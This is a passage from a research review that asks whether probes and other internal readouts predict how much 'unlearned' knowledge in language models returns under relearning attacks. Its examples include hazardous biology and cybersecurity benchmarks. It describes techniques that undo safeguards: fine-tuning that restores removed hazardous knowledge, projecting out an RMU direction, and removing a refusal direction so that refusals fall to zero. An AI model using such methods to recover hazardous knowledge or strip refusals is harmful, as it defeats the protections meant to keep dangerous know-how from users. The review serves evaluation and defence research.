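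Excess recovery can still be wrong after the retain-only gain is subtracted. If unlearning damaged the model's general ability, the model may learn more slowly than the retain-only model, and the excess will be too low. If fine-tuning repairs that damage, as it seems to have done for gradient difference, the excess will be too high. Excess recovery also has to be measured separately for each answer format. WMDP has no retain-only model. A model pretrained on text without dangerous biology could be a rough substitute, though it would also differ from the unlearned model in other ways.

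### Amount and speed

Researchers can measure how much knowledge returns or how quickly it returns. Song and colleagues define both measures for TOFU. They fine-tune each checkpoint on data about some of the forgotten authors and test it on the others, then do the same with the retain-only model.

They measure the amount of recovery by counting revived answers. An answer is revived if its word-overlap score was less than half the original model's score before fine-tuning and is at least half afterwards. Excess revival is the share of answers revived in the unlearned checkpoint minus the share revived in the retain-only model. The subtraction matters because a model could reach half the original score on some questions just by picking up the style of the answers. Llama-2-7B already averaged 0.36 before it had learned anything about the authors, and half its trained score would be only 0.49.

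Song and colleagues measure the speed of recovery by steps to recovery, the first fine-tuning step at which the average probability of the correct answers on held-out questions reaches half the original model's level. Some checkpoints don't reach that level before fine-tuning ends. Their values are censored, meaning the researcher knows only that recovery would take longer than the test lasted. If the test ran for 100 steps, recording such a checkpoint as 100 would understate the time it needs, and dropping it would remove the most robust checkpoints from the comparison.

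The ranking of checkpoints can depend on whether we measure the amount of recovery or its speed. One checkpoint might reach half the original level in 20 steps and then stop improving, while another takes 60 steps but eventually recovers almost everything. The first is more worrying if an attacker can do only a little fine-tuning, and the second if the attacker has more time.

The amount recovered also depends on the starting accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test and notes that gains are hard to compare when checkpoints start from different accuracies. A checkpoint that rises from 25% to 60% gains more than one that rises from 45% to 60%, but both end at the same accuracy. The paper therefore saves a checkpoint after every pass of unlearning and compares methods at nearly equal starting accuracy. A study of probes needs the same precaution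 because checkpoints with weaker unlearning may have both higher probe accuracy and higher accuracy after fine-tuning. The probe would then seem to predict recovery, even though the model's ordinary answers would have predicted it just as well.

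## Why might a decodable answer return easily, and why can an undecodable one return too?

Checkpoints that answer equally badly can recover very different amounts of knowledge when fine-tuned. Probe accuracy might explain part of the difference, because an answer that is decodable late in the network may need only a small change in the weights to reach the output again. But an undecodable answer can also return, because fine-tuning acts on the weights, and a probe reads only the activations those weights produce on certain prompts.

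### The short way back to the output

Suppose unlearning has changed only the output layer, and a probe fitted to the last hidden state still picks the right answers. Copying the probe's weights into the output layer would then bring the answers back. Song and colleagues argue more generally that the closer knowledge is to the model's output pathway, the less fine-tuning it takes to restore it.

Fine-tuning can find such a change quickly. Consider one step of training on the output layer alone, using a question whose hidden state is h. For another question, with hidden state h′, this step changes the logits by

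η · (y − p) · (h · h′),

where η is the learning rate, p is the list of probabilities the model gave to each token, and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The correct token's logit rises for every question whose hidden state points in a similar direction to h. If the hidden states still group questions by their answers, training on a few questions will help with the others.

Training on some questions directly helps the model recover answers that other questions share, such as the letters A to D. It doesn't directly help with an answer that is unique to one question, such as a book title that belongs to one author. That title can still return if unlearning suppressed all the titles in the same way, because undoing the suppression for some of them undoes it for the rest.

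The argument is weaker for an answer that is decodable only in a middle layer, because the later layers also have to carry it to the output. Fine-tuning may therefore have to change more weights.

### A direction that the output layer ignores

The proof by Reisizadeh and colleagues that hidden states can keep an answer the output no longer reveals relies on a direction that the output layer ignores. Let S be the sensitive content of the correct response, R the last hidden state, Z the token the model produces and C the text it has read so far. Pick any direction v, a vector of length one. The theorem then takes three steps:

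1. Split the hidden state into R = r₀ + (μ + ζ)·v + ξ. Here r₀ is the average hidden state, μ is the average position along v for a given S, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is everything at right angles to v.
2. Assume that ζ follows a normal distribution with variance τ², and that ζ and ξ are independent of S and C. The hidden state then contains at least ½·log(1 + N(μ)/τ²) of information about S. N is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ is normally distributed.
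3. Move the hidden state along v and see how the logits change. If every token's logit changes by the same amount per unit of distance, give or take ε, softmax cancels almost all of the change. The output then reveals at most ε²·Var(μ) about S to someone who already knows C.

For example, let μ be normally distributed with variance 15, and let τ² = 1. The hidden state then holds at least ½·log₂(16) = 2 bits, enough to identify one of four options. If ε is 0.01, the output carries at most about 0.002 bits. The information in the hidden state depends on the layers below the output layer, while the information in the output also depends on the output layer itself, so the first can be large while the second is close to zero.

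Recovery could then be easy, because adding a single pattern of weights to the output layer would make the answer visible again. The pattern would raise some tokens' logits and lower others' according to the position along the direction v.

The theorem's assumptions are strong, since a real model computes the whole hidden state from the prompt and ξ would normally depend on C. The lower bound also drops to zero if S has only a few possible values, such as four letters, even when a probe could easily tell them apart. An output layer is also unlikely to ignore any direction completely. With 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the 4,096 entries of v would have to satisfy 32,000 equations. A direction that the layer nearly ignores is more plausible.

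### Evidence that the output changes first

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. When a classifier trains for long enough, its last hidden states for each class cluster around that class's average, and the output weights for the class point towards the same average. They prove that if these averages stay fixed, gradient ascent on one class turns that class's output weights directly away from its average. In real unlearned models, the forgotten class's weights moved well out of line with its average, while the other classes' weights mostly stayed aligned.

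They then applied unlearning methods to the output layer alone. Training only that layer on random labels reduced accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero and left accuracy on the other classes at 93.4%. Training the whole network on random labels gave zero and 92.9%. The two models were therefore hard to distinguish by testing their outputs, although the first had exactly the same hidden states as the original model.

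The probe results were more mixed when the methods could change the whole network. The table gives accuracy on one forgotten class in each of two datasets. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the forgotten class, and NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Model | Output, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
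| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% |

Fitting this probe amounts to retraining the output layer on labelled images of the forgotten class, so its accuracy also measures recovery. The probe's accuracy on a model retrained without that class shows how much of the recovery comes from new learning. On CIFAR-10, models unlearned with random labels or SalUn score about 15 points higher than the retrained model, which is good evidence that they still held information about the class. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model scores higher than every unlearned model and the original, so high probe accuracy there isn't evidence of leftover knowledge.

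In language models, the MLPs seem to keep their stored facts while the way the model uses them changes. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, called value vectors, which researchers think store facts. The prompt determines the weighting, through numbers called coefficients. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B forget ten well-known concepts each. They used gradient difference and DPO, the preference-training method on which NPO is based. Then they restored one kind of component at a time from the original model, five layers at a time, and calculated

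1 − (error after restoring / error before restoring),

where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits. A score of 1 means the original logits have returned in full.

Restoring the value vectors scored below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring the attention outputs scored at least 0.3 from the middle layers onwards, and restoring attention and coefficients together reached more than 0.9. Restoring only the coefficients of the last two or three layers scored 0.8. This suggests that unlearning mostly changed how the model retrieved the facts, with much of the effect close to the output. However, the restored coefficients and attention outputs came from running the original model on the same questions, so they could have contained some of the answer, a problem that doesn't affect the result for the value vectors.

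### Fast suppression and slow drift

The artificial-grammar experiments in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* show that a representation can long outlast the behaviour it supported. Fine-tuning on text that left out half of the grammar's rules soon cut the share of these deleted rules in the model's own text from one half to almost zero. But the model's hidden states still represented deleted and retained rules for the same symbol alike for orders of magnitude more steps.

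The paper explains the difference by how training moves the weights. Adam, the usual training algorithm, takes steps of roughly size η however large the gradient is. If the steps keep pointing the same way, t of them cover a distance of about η·t. If they point in random directions, they cover only about η·√t. Reaching a distance D therefore takes

D/η steps in a consistent direction, or (D/η)² steps at random.

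Training steadily suppresses the deleted rules in the model's output because the training text never contains them. It has no such steady effect on the hidden representation of those rules, which degrades through accumulated noise. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make suppression ten times slower and the loss of the representation a hundred times slower. Experiments at three learning rates matched both predictions. A short unlearning run with a low learning rate could therefore stop the model from giving an answer while leaving that answer fully decodable.

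The paper also reports results from retraining checkpoints on the complete grammar. Checkpoints taken after suppression but before the representation was lost relearned the rules at the three higher levels of the grammar much faster than a new model learned them. At the latest checkpoint, only the top level still had this advantage. At the lowest level, relearning was always slower than learning from scratch, because the model first had to undo the suppression. These times come from a single run.

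This supports using probes to predict recovery, but checkpoints with almost the same probe accuracy can have different recovery times. Relearning was already getting slower across checkpoints where probe accuracy was still close to 100%, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable.

The pattern was similar in ordinary language. A model with about 34 million weights was trained on mixed English and French text, then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representation of French sentences deteriorated only after that. When retrained on both languages, the earlier checkpoints recovered French immediately, while the later ones relearned it much less readily. The experiment measured representation by how differently the model encoded normal and shuffled sentences, not with a linear probe. None of these models went through a dedicated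 unlearning method, and a method such as RMU changes the hidden states directly.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on speech-recognition models that switched from one language to another. In one experiment, a model learned German and then trained only on French. After 4,000 steps, its original German decoder had dropped to 25.9% accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word. The decoder scored 25.4% even when the audio representation was shuffled, so the model had in effect lost its ability to recognize spoken German.

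Linear probes could still identify German speech sounds better in this model than in one trained only on French. The advantage was largest in the first four of twelve layers and disappeared in the last four. When both models were then trained on German, this model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps (95% confidence interval 12.3–16.2%). It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model trained on English and then French, so training on a second language can't explain most of the gain.

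Plantinga and colleagues then swapped groups of layers between the German-trained and French-only models. Swapping the earliest layers shrank the relearning advantage most. So the decodable traces and the faster relearning came from the same part of the network, far from the output. A short path to the output therefore can't be the only reason decodable knowledge returns more easily. In this case, the early layers probably gave the model useful features to build on.

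### Why RMU defeats a probe

Probes have low accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, yet fine-tuning recovers much of the knowledge. To find out how this happens, two researchers in 2024 ran the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU version on the same hazardous prompts and compared the last token's hidden states. The two models diverged sharply at layer 8 of 32, where the norm of the RMU model's hidden states became much larger, an effect RMU is designed to produce.

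The added vector, which is unrelated to the question, probably defeats a probe mainly by disrupting the layers that follow. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length, so if the added vector is ten times as long as the rest of the hidden state, the rest shrinks to about a tenth of its usual size. The later layers then process mostly the unrelated signal and may never retrieve the fact or compare the options. In that case, their hidden states would lack the answer even though RMU had left their weights unchanged. The shift alone should not be enough to defeat a probe, because if it is the same for every hidden state, the constant b in the probe's formula absorbs it.

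The researchers tested this by removing the added signal. They averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states over a handful of hazardous prompts and scaled the result to length one, giving a direction û. At every layer they then replaced each hidden state h with

h − (h · û)û,

which leaves no component along û. They used one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, and removed both at once. This restored about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had taken away on WMDP biology and 45% on cybersecurity. By Li and colleagues' figures, 71% would raise biology accuracy from 31% to about 54%. A direction averaged over a few prompts is unlikely to have supplied the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the model must have held many of them already.

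Some of the knowledge did not come back. The edited model wrote fluent sentences again, but when the researchers asked it for a drug-resistance mutation that the original model could name, its answer was that none was known. They suspect RMU also changed neurons that used to process hazardous subjects so that they now write the unrelated signal instead. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

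The researcher who fine-tuned six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on arithmetic repeated this experiment on them in 2026. Removing the direction raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 28.0% to 53.9%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. For RMU with ILU, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 57.9%. Removing random directions did not significantly restore accuracy, and general knowledge stayed about the same, so the gain was specific to the chosen direction.

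In the model trained with RMU and ILU, the researcher also found a direction that controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. Removing it cut refusals from 98% to zero but did not improve biology accuracy, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. The model's low biology accuracy was therefore not simply due to refusal.

The results for the other four methods are harder to interpret. NPO rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, but the model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. The refusal-style method, IDK+AP, rose from 34.9% to 42.1%, and the remaining two showed no confirmed recovery. The researcher tried 16 settings for each of these four methods and reported the best, which could have inflated IDK+AP's small gain. After these same edits, fewer than half of the RMU models' sampled new answers came with sound reasoning.

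Neither experiment fitted linear probes to the edited models. If the explanation for RMU is right, removing the direction that separates the unlearned model from the original should make the answer decodable from the later layers again, much as Hindi filler did for ELM. That would be easy to test. Researchers could make better use of probes by fitting them before and after removing this direction, and treating a large rise in accuracy as a warning that the knowledge may be recoverable.

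### Which changes are easy to reverse?

Even when a probe fails on two checkpoints, fine-tuning may reverse the unlearning more easily in one than in the other. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* examined this by splitting the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along the few directions that account for most of the variation, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along directions with little variation.

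The paper derives this from a simplified model of training, in which activations respond linearly to changes in the weights. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that relearning has reversed along a direction with variance σ² is approximately

1 − exp(−c·σ²·T),

where c is a positive constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Training on a few examples quickly restores the directions that many examples share, but barely affects the rest.

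To make unlearning harder to reverse, the paper removes high-variance directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. Adding this step to RMU alone made little difference, with accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after relearning at 53.9%, compared with 54.6% for ordinary RMU. The step helped more when combined with an existing technique that removes high-variance directions from the training gradients. It reduced that technique's accuracy after relearning from 50.5% to 43.3%, even though accuracy before relearning was slightly higher (31.7% instead of 28.0%).

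A checkpoint can score near chance on a probe because of a large disturbance in a few shared directions, which fine-tuning soon removes, or because of changes in many low-variance directions, which last longer. Probe accuracy can't be used to tell which kind of change caused the low score.

### When a probe reads something the model does not use

A probe can also make the opposite error and detect information that plays little part in producing the answer. For example, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* edited Pythia-70M to remove the direction a probe used to detect memorised text. The probe worked even on passages outside its training data, and the model can recite texts such as a well-known software licence. If recitation depended on that direction, removing it should have disrupted recitation.

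But the model still recited the memorised text. The average log-probability of the memorised tokens fell by at most 0.116, which makes a typical token about 11% less likely. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal, so the model could have used the rebuilt signal instead. Still, the small effect suggests that the probe was mostly detecting a by-product of memorisation.

Such a probe is of little use for predicting differences in what checkpoints later recover, because its accuracy hardly changes between them. After four standard unlearning methods, log-probability per token on the memorised passages fell by 0.02 to 62, but the probe's accuracy at the last layer stayed between 86% and 93%.

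### Four possible outcomes

A checkpoint's answers may or may not be decodable, and they may or may not return. Three of these four combinations have examples, though one of them depends heavily on the recovery test.

| Probe result before recovery | Result of the recovery test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Returned | Deleted grammar rules shortly after suppression |
| Decodable | Did not return | A planted sentence, after fine-tuning on background text |
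| Not decodable | Returned | RMU on Zephyr-7B |
| Not decodable | Did not return | No clear example in an unlearned language model |

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* also tested a four-layer transformer that had learned to recall the planted sentence. After unlearning, the probe still separated memorised from control text perfectly. Fine-tuning on background text did not bring the sentence back, but a single step of training on the sentence itself did. Whether the same checkpoint counts as recovered therefore depends on the test. Similarly, Yong and colleagues' Amnesiac model, an image classifier, stayed fairly decodable but never reached the recovery threshold.

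The closest candidate for the last row is a method that Reisizadeh and colleagues designed to make answers harder to extract from hidden states. They compared it with NPO on a benchmark of news articles, where the original model scored 56.3 for verbatim recall. Relearning raised the NPO model's score from 0.3 to 41.5 and the new method's from 0.9 to 26.8, a smaller but still large recovery. On TOFU, the two methods ended with the same score after relearning.

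One checkpoint in the study of principal components recovered much less. Its unlearning combined both ways of removing high-variance directions with a method that disrupts MLP outputs. Relearning raised its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 25.9% to only 31.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. None of the study's five evaluation measures is a probe, so it is unclear whether the answers were still decodable before relearning.

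## Do other readouts find what a linear probe misses?

Other readouts sometimes recover answers that linear probes miss, most notably after RMU. But each depends on its own assumptions, so when two readouts disagree, the one that finds more is not necessarily right. The table compares the readouts by what researchers must train and what they must assume before treating a low score as evidence of removal.

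| Readout | What researchers train | What a low score assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A small classifier at each layer | Weighted sums could have separated the answers |
| Trained text decoder | A copy of the output layer at each layer | The training questions were enough to find the answers |
| Logit lens | Nothing | The hidden states use the same coordinates as the last layer |
| Tuned lens | A correction at each layer | The correction did not learn the suppression too |
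| Activation patching | Nothing | The original model could have used the hidden states |

### Training a decoder to write the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that multiple-choice probes are too easy to defeat, because unlearning only has to disturb the ranking of a few tokens at one position, and the model might still hold enough information to write out the answer. They built a readout that writes text. At each layer, they take a copy of the unlearned model's output layer and train it to predict each token of the correct answer from the hidden state just before it, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They train on 80% of the forget-set questions, then have the copy write answers to the other 20%.

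They tried this on three benchmarks. For TOFU, a separate model checks whether each written answer implies the correct one. MUSE-News tests recall of BBC news articles, word for word and through short questions. For WMDP biology, they removed the four answer options, asked the questions in open-ended form, and had a language model grade each answer from 1 to 4 by how much it revealed.

On TOFU, almost every method leaked more from the hidden layers than from the output, and the news results were similar. In one news example, a model unlearned with NPO was asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party. It answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

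On WMDP, RMU looked best at unlearning when measured by multiple choice, with 31.2% accuracy compared with 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. But with trained decoders, RMU leaked substantially more than either. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes may miss knowledge that RMU leaves in the model.

### How much could the decoder learn by itself?

The decoder computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it is linear and can't read more complicated patterns than a linear probe can. If it finds more, the reason must be another difference, such as having a label for every token, reading many positions, or not needing the model to match an answer to a letter.

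The decoder is also much larger than a four-letter probe. For Zephyr-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the decoder has about 131 million weights and the probe about 16,000. Reisizadeh and colleagues limit overfitting by starting from the model's own output layer and stopping training once results no longer improve. They also test the decoder on new questions, so memorised answers can raise its score only if those questions overlap with the training questions.

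But the decoder can still learn what answers in the dataset tend to look like. After training on hundreds of answers about dangerous biology, it might write fluent text that uses the right vocabulary and mentions the right kind of organism. A grader that gives partial credit could score that text above the RMU model's own output, even if the decoder had found no specific fact.

A control task would help measure how much of the apparent leak comes from the decoder. Researchers could pair each training question with the answer to a different question and train the same decoder on these mismatched pairs. It would learn the vocabulary and style of the answers but not which answer belongs to which question. If it scored almost as well as the original decoder on the held-out questions, most of the apparent leak would come from the decoder. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run this control or decode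 a retain-only model.

The test sets are small as well. Holding out a fifth of TOFU's 400 questions leaves 80 for testing, so a score near 20% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The original model's answers pass the check only 26.7% of the time, and the standard unlearned models' answers pass 15.6–22.4% of the time, which leaves little room to measure a difference. An 80/20 split of the 100 news questions leaves 20 for testing.

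Training the decoder at the last layer amounts to a small relearning attack. It fine-tunes the output layer on some forgotten answers and tests the model on others, much as Deeb and Roger did with all the weights. A high score at this layer therefore both predicts recovery and is a form of it. Fine-tuning experiments have already shown that RMU leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, so the leak that Reisizadeh and colleagues report is plausible, but its size is unknown without the missing controls.

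### Recognising the answer among options

A linear readout gave nearly the opposite result for RMU in the same month, September 2026. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and measures which one the suspect recognises. For each multiple-choice question, Dingeto takes the hidden state at the last token of every option. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Dingeto uses the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect options as a direction, and counts the option furthest along it as the recognised answer. Dingeto then compares the method's accuracy with its accuracy on questions the model never knew, which is usually somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing.

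The readout worked well on models whose answers were hidden. It identified the right option 93% of the time in a model that needed a password to answer properly, and 90% of the time in one trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts hidden states on harmful requests. After unlearning, its accuracy fell close to the 35% baseline for unknown questions in both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma fell from 85% to 39% after RMU, and Qwen fell from 85% to 36% after RMU and 38% after NPO.

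Dingeto treats a fall to this baseline as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but does not rule out relearning. The NPO result matters because NPO trains only on the model's output, so it might be expected to leave the answers decodable. The result also differs from the decoder results, where NPO models leaked too.

The two studies could be compatible, because a hidden state could support a written answer without marking one of four options as correct, or because the decoders could have supplied some of the knowledge they appeared to find. On Zephyr-7B, the model used for the WMDP decoders, the accuracy of Dingeto's readout fell less, from 91% to 46% after RMU and to 51% after NPO. Earlier letter probes on RMU versions of Zephyr-7B had scored near chance. Recognition may therefore detect a little knowledge that a letter probe misses, although Dingeto tested it on questions the original model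 knew, which makes any remaining knowledge easier to see. Running both readouts on the same checkpoint and questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the test format.

### Reading every layer through the output layer

The logit lens avoids the problem of what a readout learns because it is not trained. It takes the hidden state h at an earlier layer, applies the model's usual rescaling, and then applies the model's output layer. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) credits the method to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous researcher who described it in 2020. In GPT-2, the predictions read from successive layers moved fairly steadily towards the final output.

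This works only if a direction that means "Paris" at the last layer means much the same at layer 10, which is doubtful even in ordinary models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) measured a systematic bias of around four to five bits at most layers. It proposes a tuned lens, which multiplies h by a matrix and adds a vector before applying the output layer. Training the matrix and vector so that the prediction matches the model's final output greatly reduces the bias.

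A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which is a problem for an unlearned model because unlearning has changed that output. If the training text includes forget-set material, the lens may learn to suppress the answers too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the more general point that a tuned lens is designed to show what a model will probably predict, not what it is computing.

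Unlearning can also change the direction of a model's hidden states. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared hidden states for the same input before and after unlearning. Their directions were nearly the same through the first two thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. In those later layers, the logit lens could fail to find an answer either because the answer is gone or because the hidden state has changed direction. For this reason, Song and colleagues use a Jacobian lens, which first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the hidden state and then decodes the result.

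A high logit-lens score is therefore good evidence that an answer survives, but a low score is only weak evidence that it was removed. Some studies still treat low scores as confirmation of removal. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) does this after unlearning at two middle layers reduced recall through the lens to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi. *FALCON* (2025) also presents low scores as a sign of lasting removal, but it adds that prolonged attacks recovered little. Such an extra test is needed because some unlearning methods, such as RMU, add a long vector to the hidden states that could make both the lens and a probe miss a surviving answer.

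### Putting the hidden states into the original model

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another and measures what changes. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use it to let the original model interpret the unlearned model's hidden states. Their Unlearning Depth Score works as follows for one TOFU question:

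1. Give the original model the question and its correct answer, and record the log-probability of each token in the key part of the answer, such as a name or a genre.
2. Run the retain-only model on the same text. At one layer, copy its hidden states into the original model at the positions that predict those tokens, and let the original model's remaining layers finish the computation.
3. Record the average fall in log-probability, Δ₁. Repeat this for every layer, and keep the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05.
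4. Do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states to get Δ₂ for each layer.
5. Divide Δ₂ by Δ₁ at each layer, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
6. Average these ratios over the layers, weighting each by its Δ₁.

A score of 0 means the unlearned model's hidden states do no damage to the answer, and a score of 1 means they damage it at least as much as those of the retain-only model, which never learned the fact. Step 2 is needed because the original model still knows the fact and may supply part of the answer itself. The retain-only model shows how much of the answer is lost even with that help.

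Lee and colleagues checked the scale on models trained on different amounts of the forget set. For the smallest Llama model, the score was 0.15 when 10% of the forget set was missing from training, 0.50 when half was missing and 1 when all of it was missing. The last score is 1 by definition, because that model was the reference.

Lee and colleagues' worked example uses IdkDPO, a refusal-style model that learned to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. The key phrase is "historical fiction", the genre of a made-up author. To compare methods, they calculated a logit-lens score in the same way, using the fall in log-probability when they applied the original model's output layer directly to each layer. The table gives the fall under each method for some of the layers.

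| Layer | Lens: retain-only | Lens: unlearned | Lens ratio | Patching: retain-only | Patching: unlearned | Patching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.67 | Too small | – | – |
| 7 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

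The weighted average of the patching ratios in these rows is

(0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436) / (0.053 + 0.346 + 0.838 + 1.299 + 1.713) = 0.20.

The same calculation for the logit lens gives 0.76. The published scores, which include the layers that the table omits, are 0.21 for patching and 0.80 for the lens. Patching therefore still detects most of the knowledge, while the lens detects little of it.

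Layer 13 shows why patching is more believable than the lens here. With the lens, a typical answer token keeps only 8% of its original probability in the unlearned model, but 40% in the retain-only model. Unlearning cannot leave a model with less knowledge of an author than a model never trained on that author, so the extra drop must come from a change in the hidden states that the output layer can't decode. When the original model's later layers process the unlearned model's hidden states, a typical token keeps 74% of its probability. At layer 15, the last one, no layers remain to correct the change, so the two methods agree.

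The answer is not deeply hidden in this example. If the text already contains the words that lead up to the genre, the original output layer still gives a typical token 65% of its original probability, even at the last layer. Refusal training may have mainly changed how the model begins its answer, as Yoon and colleagues found for other methods.

An average score can also hide large differences between questions. In a model trained by another method on "I don't know" answers, yes/no questions scored 0.62, but names, titles and other facts all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but has no particular relation to a book title.

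Patching can score a title that belongs to a single author, which a linear probe cannot name. It also remains useful without a retain-only model. When Lee and colleagues left out steps 2 and 3 and averaged Δ₂ over all layers, the ranking of 150 unlearned TOFU models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994. This suggests that the simplified version could be used on WMDP, although they tested only TOFU.

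### Measuring change without reading an answer

Some internal measurements don't look for an answer at all. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs. At one layer, the researcher builds a table K of the similarities between every pair of inputs in the first model, and a table L for the second, after subtracting the average hidden state from each. CKA is then

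sum of K × L over matching entries / √(sum of K² × sum of L²).

A CKA value of 1 means the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale. CKA therefore avoids the logit lens's problem with rotated coordinates, but one missing fact would hardly change its value. Fisher information measures how strongly each weight influences the model's predictions. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight.

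*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used both to study whether forgetting could be reversed, and added a simpler measure, the mean PCA distance. At each layer, this is how far unlearning moves the average hidden state in the plane of the two directions along which the original model's hidden states vary most. The next table shows this distance for Yi-6B after 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent on research abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

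| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning | Retain-set accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Accuracy after unlearning was low in all three cases, but the distance clearly separated the model that failed to recover from the other two. CKA and Fisher information showed a similar pattern. CKA stayed low at the highest learning rate, but after milder unlearning it remained high or recovered. Xu and colleagues conclude that such measurements predict whether forgetting is reversible, as long as the relearning data and budget are fixed.

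However, the other readouts detected a model that was broken overall. Even after retraining on the forgotten material itself, the third model could not learn it or answer questions about retained material. A developer choosing between working checkpoints needs readouts that can detect smaller differences.

The distance is also hard to compare across methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an NPO checkpoint had moved less than a gradient-ascent checkpoint (a distance of 1.26 versus 2.56) but also recovered less. It went from 20.6% to 43.6%, while the gradient-ascent checkpoint went from 0% to 77.2%. Recovery also depended heavily on the relearning data. For one Yi-6B checkpoint, a sample of forgotten material one tenth the size of the forget set raised accuracy from zero to 67.3%, but the same amount of retain-set data raised it to only 0.05%.

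*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) uses the Information Difference Index to estimate the mutual information between a network's intermediate features and the forgotten labels. In principle, this estimate includes information that no linear probe can separate, but it does not show how easily fine-tuning could use that information.

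### How do the measurements compare?

Lee and colleagues compared 20 metrics on TOFU, most of them based on the model's output, for faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness is how well a metric distinguishes 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it, measured as an AUROC. Stability is how little the score changes when an unlearned model is compressed or retrained on the forget set for one pass, after allowing for the change in a retain-only model. For the stability tests, they used the 150 unlearned models, produced by eight methods, but excluded those that had lost too much general ability or that the metric did not classify as unlearned.

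The table includes the four internal measurements and the truth ratio, the most faithful output metric, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Here, CKA and Fisher information measure how closely the unlearned model resembles the retain-only model.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.234 |
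| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.812 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.013 |

CKA and Fisher information did poorly on faithfulness because neither depends directly on what the model knows. The depth score did best, but only slightly better than the truth ratio. The faithfulness test used 60 models that either had or had not been trained on the facts. None had been through unlearning, so the test does not show how well a metric detects answers that unlearning has hidden.

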